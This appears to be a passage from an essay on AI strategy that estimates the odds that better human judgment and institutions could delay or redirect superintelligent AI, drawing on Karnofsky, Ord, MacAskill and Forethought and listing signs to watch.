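| Condition | Responsive | Unresponsive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large enough to matter | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Reaches the people who decide | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| They choose restraint or redirection | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Rivals keep to it | 70% | 10% | 40% |
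| All four, and in time | 4.5% | Almost zero | 2.3% |

The averages match the cautious guesses, but the true chance of success is 2.3%, four times the product of the averages. Nearly all of that chance comes from the responsive world, so it makes sense to choose projects that would do well there.

A safer design at the leading company could help even if no rival copied it, and dropping that last condition raises the cautious estimate from 0.6% to 1.4%. Having several teams try would also improve the odds. One project has a 6% chance of being both large enough and used by the right people (20% of 30%). If ten projects had independent chances, there would be a 46% chance that at least one met both conditions, and the overall estimate would rise to about 4%. Real projects would probably fail for some of the same reasons, so ten would help somewhat less than that.

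Multiplying is still worth doing, though. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay noted that some of the best forecasters routinely break questions down this way. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who used a chain of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), accepts that the method can be biased but notes that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go right. His estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 rose from about 5% to more than 10% in roughly a year, which shows that even careful estimates can be unstable.

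One way to check these guesses is to combine some of them and see whether the result is still believable. The first three cautious guesses imply a chance of about 3% that a large enough improvement reaches decision-makers in time. Anyone who finds that absurdly low has reason to raise at least one of the three.

### Everyone, or a few hundred people?

A broad programme would try to improve reasoning everywhere, through schools, the press and public debate, while a targeted one might focus on a few hundred officials, laboratory leaders and negotiators. Beckstead (2013), in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, describes the choice as between improving humanity's ability to deal with many possible challenges and preparing for specific pivotal ones.

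Historical examples seem to support the broad approach. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Beckstead's example of someone in 1500 who reads a novel about telephones and wants future people to have them. This person knows too little to design them and would do better to become a teacher. Tomasik similarly imagines an altruist in 1800 who couldn't have picked the right specific cause but might have guessed that peace and wisdom would be important.

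The philosopher Toby Ord replies that these comparisons are misleading because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. Someone in 1500 had no such risk to work on. Ord also points out that broad work already gets tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work.

Ord's reply seems right for ASI. People know roughly what they are worried about and which companies are building it, and they may have only a few years. A $10 million programme would provide about $33,000 for each of 300 decision-makers, which might pay for a good adviser. Spread across all Americans, it would provide three cents each, which may not buy anything noticeable.

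Targeting loses value as people leave their jobs. If a third of the 300 changed jobs each year, only about 90 would remain after three years. Written procedures, software and permanent advisory staff would outlast the people who first used them, so they're probably a better investment than briefings.

Leaders also need the public to tolerate what they agree to. Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes depend more on improving everyone's reasoning or that of the clearest thinkers. But most Americans were already telling pollsters in 2026 that AI was moving too fast, so for now society seems to lack ways to turn that opinion into decisions. In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Raymond Douglas suspects that the best version of societal uplift might have to give people some direct influence as well as better tools for thinking.

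### Karnofsky's doubts

A commenter asked Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, whether prediction markets, improved voting systems and other new institutions might make civilisation competent enough to handle AI. Karnofsky called this a good goal that could help, but he didn't consider it a priority because advanced AI may arrive soon, while an experimental institution may need decades to grow from a small trial into something that influences national decisions.

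Karnofsky also thought it was very hard to identify specific reforms that would improve all decision-making. Circumstances change, so nobody can reliably predict the long-run effects of something like a new voting system. It seemed more urgent to him to find out which measures would most reduce the biggest risks, and then which institutional changes would help the world judge and act on those measures.

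Douglas answers the first doubt by arguing that existing AI is underused and that the hardest areas need few users. This argument works better for software than for laws. A second answer is that nobody knows the deadline. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, reports that Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, although Ord can't rule out its arrival within nine months. Ord thinks governments should hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

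Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that people should weigh both how likely each timeline is and how much good they could do in it. It compares worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably do the most good if people have two to ten years, and efforts to improve the world that follows if they have more than ten. Later automation is also likely to lead to a slower intelligence explosion, which gives institutions more warning and more help from AI they can control.

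A longer delay isn't better in every respect. The note very roughly estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because the danger of a few people seizing power is lower. By the same rough estimate, such a future would be worth 55–90% more in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045.

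Under the illustrative odds used earlier, a three-year project has a 67% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has a 32% chance. The slower project would therefore have to do about twice as much good if it succeeded to be an equally good bet. Some ten-year reforms could do that much good, but Karnofsky's first doubt is still a strong reason to put most of the effort into faster projects.

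Voting reform supports his second doubt. In most elections, each voter picks one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins. Decades of research have favoured alternatives such as approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they like. Yet MacAskill writes in the Forethought essay that he knows of no major institution that has applied this research to a significant degree. The people who would have to approve a new voting system usually won under the old one, so they could lose power by changing it.

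One good answer is to start from a particular decision, as Karnofsky recommends. We don't need a theory of good government to see that two countries with an incident channel should agree on what counts as an incident.

Another option is to make reforms temporary when their long-run effects are unclear. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. After five years its members started negotiating permanent terms, which came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped bring in countries other than the United States. The same approach could work well for rules on reporting AI incidents. It's riskier for a halt to ASI, because the agreement might expire just when it was most needed.

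### How it could backfire

When the chance of success is small, even a slight chance of doing harm matters. A project with a 0.6% chance of preventing a disaster isn't worth doing if it has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad one. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says almost anything people do about AI could have bad side effects, and he doubts anyone can be much more than 50% confident of improving the very long run. The interviewer thinks some projects have about a 60% chance of looking helpful a few decades from now, if they matter at all.

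The most obvious danger is that only cautious developers hold back. Carlsmith notes that if a safer method costs more or produces a less capable system, careful developers who use it fall behind unless everyone else has to use it too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) similarly warn in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* that others may step in if campaigners discourage some investors or developers.

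Karnofsky rejects the common view that every AI company would slow down if the others did. He says some developers don't believe in the risks and others may be willing to accept them. He thinks Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, and he would expect progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

Karnofsky has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since he works at Anthropic and his wife co-founded it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since also called for shared pacing. But if even one leading developer prefers a race, inspection won't help. In the racing game, a company that gets 3 points if both sides slow down and 3.5 if both race would race even if it were certain to be caught. Only a law or some other penalty would stop it, and Karnofsky agrees that risk can't fall to a low level without government policy.

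Building tools could also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the effect would be very small for tools like negotiation software, which might attract investment to AI but would also draw talented people away from more central work. Tools that automate research are more worrying, because the same techniques could help to build stronger models. Under the odds used earlier, bringing ASI forward by a month would lower a six-year project's chance of finishing in time by about 0.3 percentage points. That's a small reduction for one project, but every other safety project would lose the same month.

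Better tools for understanding people can also help manipulators. Forethought warns that governments could use AI surveillance to punish people for what they seem to be thinking, and that companies could bias their models without quite admitting it to themselves. Early mistakes may also be hard to undo. People may go on trusting the first fact-checking system they adopt after a better one appears, and new models learn partly from text that older models wrote. The difficulty of undoing mistakes is a problem for the advice to build tools early, and a good reason for developers to make switching easy.

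Finally, targeted improvement could concentrate power. MacAskill discusses a surprisingly good argument for doing this on purpose. Suppose the future goes well only if people get two big decisions right. If two people each make one decision independently, with a 50% chance of getting it right, the chance that both are right is 25%. A single leader with a 40% chance of getting both right, who otherwise gets both wrong, does better.

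But the same leader gets everything wrong 60% of the time, compared with 25% for the independent pair. If two mistakes would be far worse than one, it's safer to divide the decisions. MacAskill also warns that people who want to empower responsible leaders may choose badly, or may decide that they themselves are the most responsible. He generally prefers systems that spread power and help people cooperate. This means offering legislators, courts and rival companies the same advice and tools that a president is offered.

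### If it comes too late to delay anything

If ASI arrives on schedule and people still have some control over it, they would have to decide who gives it instructions, what rights (if any) AI systems should have, and who may claim the resources of space. MacAskill expects space resources to go by default to whichever country or company gets there first. Superintelligent advisers could help with these decisions, but only if officials trusted them enough to use them. Work on better judgment could pay off here even if it did nothing to slow ASI down.

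In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which a near-best future is still within reach. It's meant as an intermediate stage that puts people in a better position to work out where to go next, since nobody knows what the best society would look like and past designs for utopia look bad in hindsight. A viatopia might have very little risk of catastrophe, plenty of material wealth, and ways for better arguments to win over time, and it would keep many different futures open.

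MacAskill contrasts this with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks won't be enough when many huge problems arrive together. For example, people would have no way to decide between curing diseases sooner and taking longer to become wiser.

A viatopia requires less agreement than a utopia, because people who want very different futures can all want to avoid war and keep their options open. This partly answers one reader's objection that "we" can't agree on anything important, so hoping for a useful consensus is itself utopian. But people would still have to agree on who holds power in the meantime, which may be the hardest part.

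The potential gain is large enough to affect priorities. Suppose people have an 80% chance of keeping control of AI, and that if they do, the future would be worth 50% as much as the best one possible. Raising that 50% to 55% would add four points to the expected value of the future (80% of 5), as much as reducing the risk of losing control by eight percentage points (8% of 50).

We can also add late success to the original estimate. Under the cautious guesses, there is about a 3% chance that a large enough improvement reaches the right people only after ASI has arrived. If that were worth a tenth as much as a successful delay or redirection, it would add the equivalent of 0.3 percentage points to the original 0.6%. This is generous, because it assumes that the first ASI leaves people able to make decisions.

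### Signs to watch

Evidence over the next year or two could move each of the five guesses.

| Condition | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| The improvement arrives in time | Capability scores return to the pace of early 2025 | AI research keeps accelerating without more chips or staff |
| It is large enough to matter | Official records show that forecasts changed important decisions | Officials buy the tools but decide as before |
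| It reaches the people who decide | The United States and China publish a shared definition of a reportable AI incident | A serious incident becomes public and nobody has used the channel |
| They choose restraint or redirection | A company stops training at a limit it set in advance, or Congress passes a law that binds all developers | Companies loosen their limits as they approach them |
| Rivals keep to it | Each side lets the other test inspection equipment in its data centres | Countries stockpile chips, or many more developers reach the frontier |

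The shared definition of an incident is a good example because it takes little effort and is easy to observe. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the two governments will publish one by the end of 2027 if better judgment is going to reach the people who decide, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Publication should then raise the cautious 30% estimate that better judgment will reach them to about 56%, and the chance of success from 0.6% to about 1%. If the governments don't publish a definition by then, the 30% should fall to about 18%, and the chance of success to about 0.3%.
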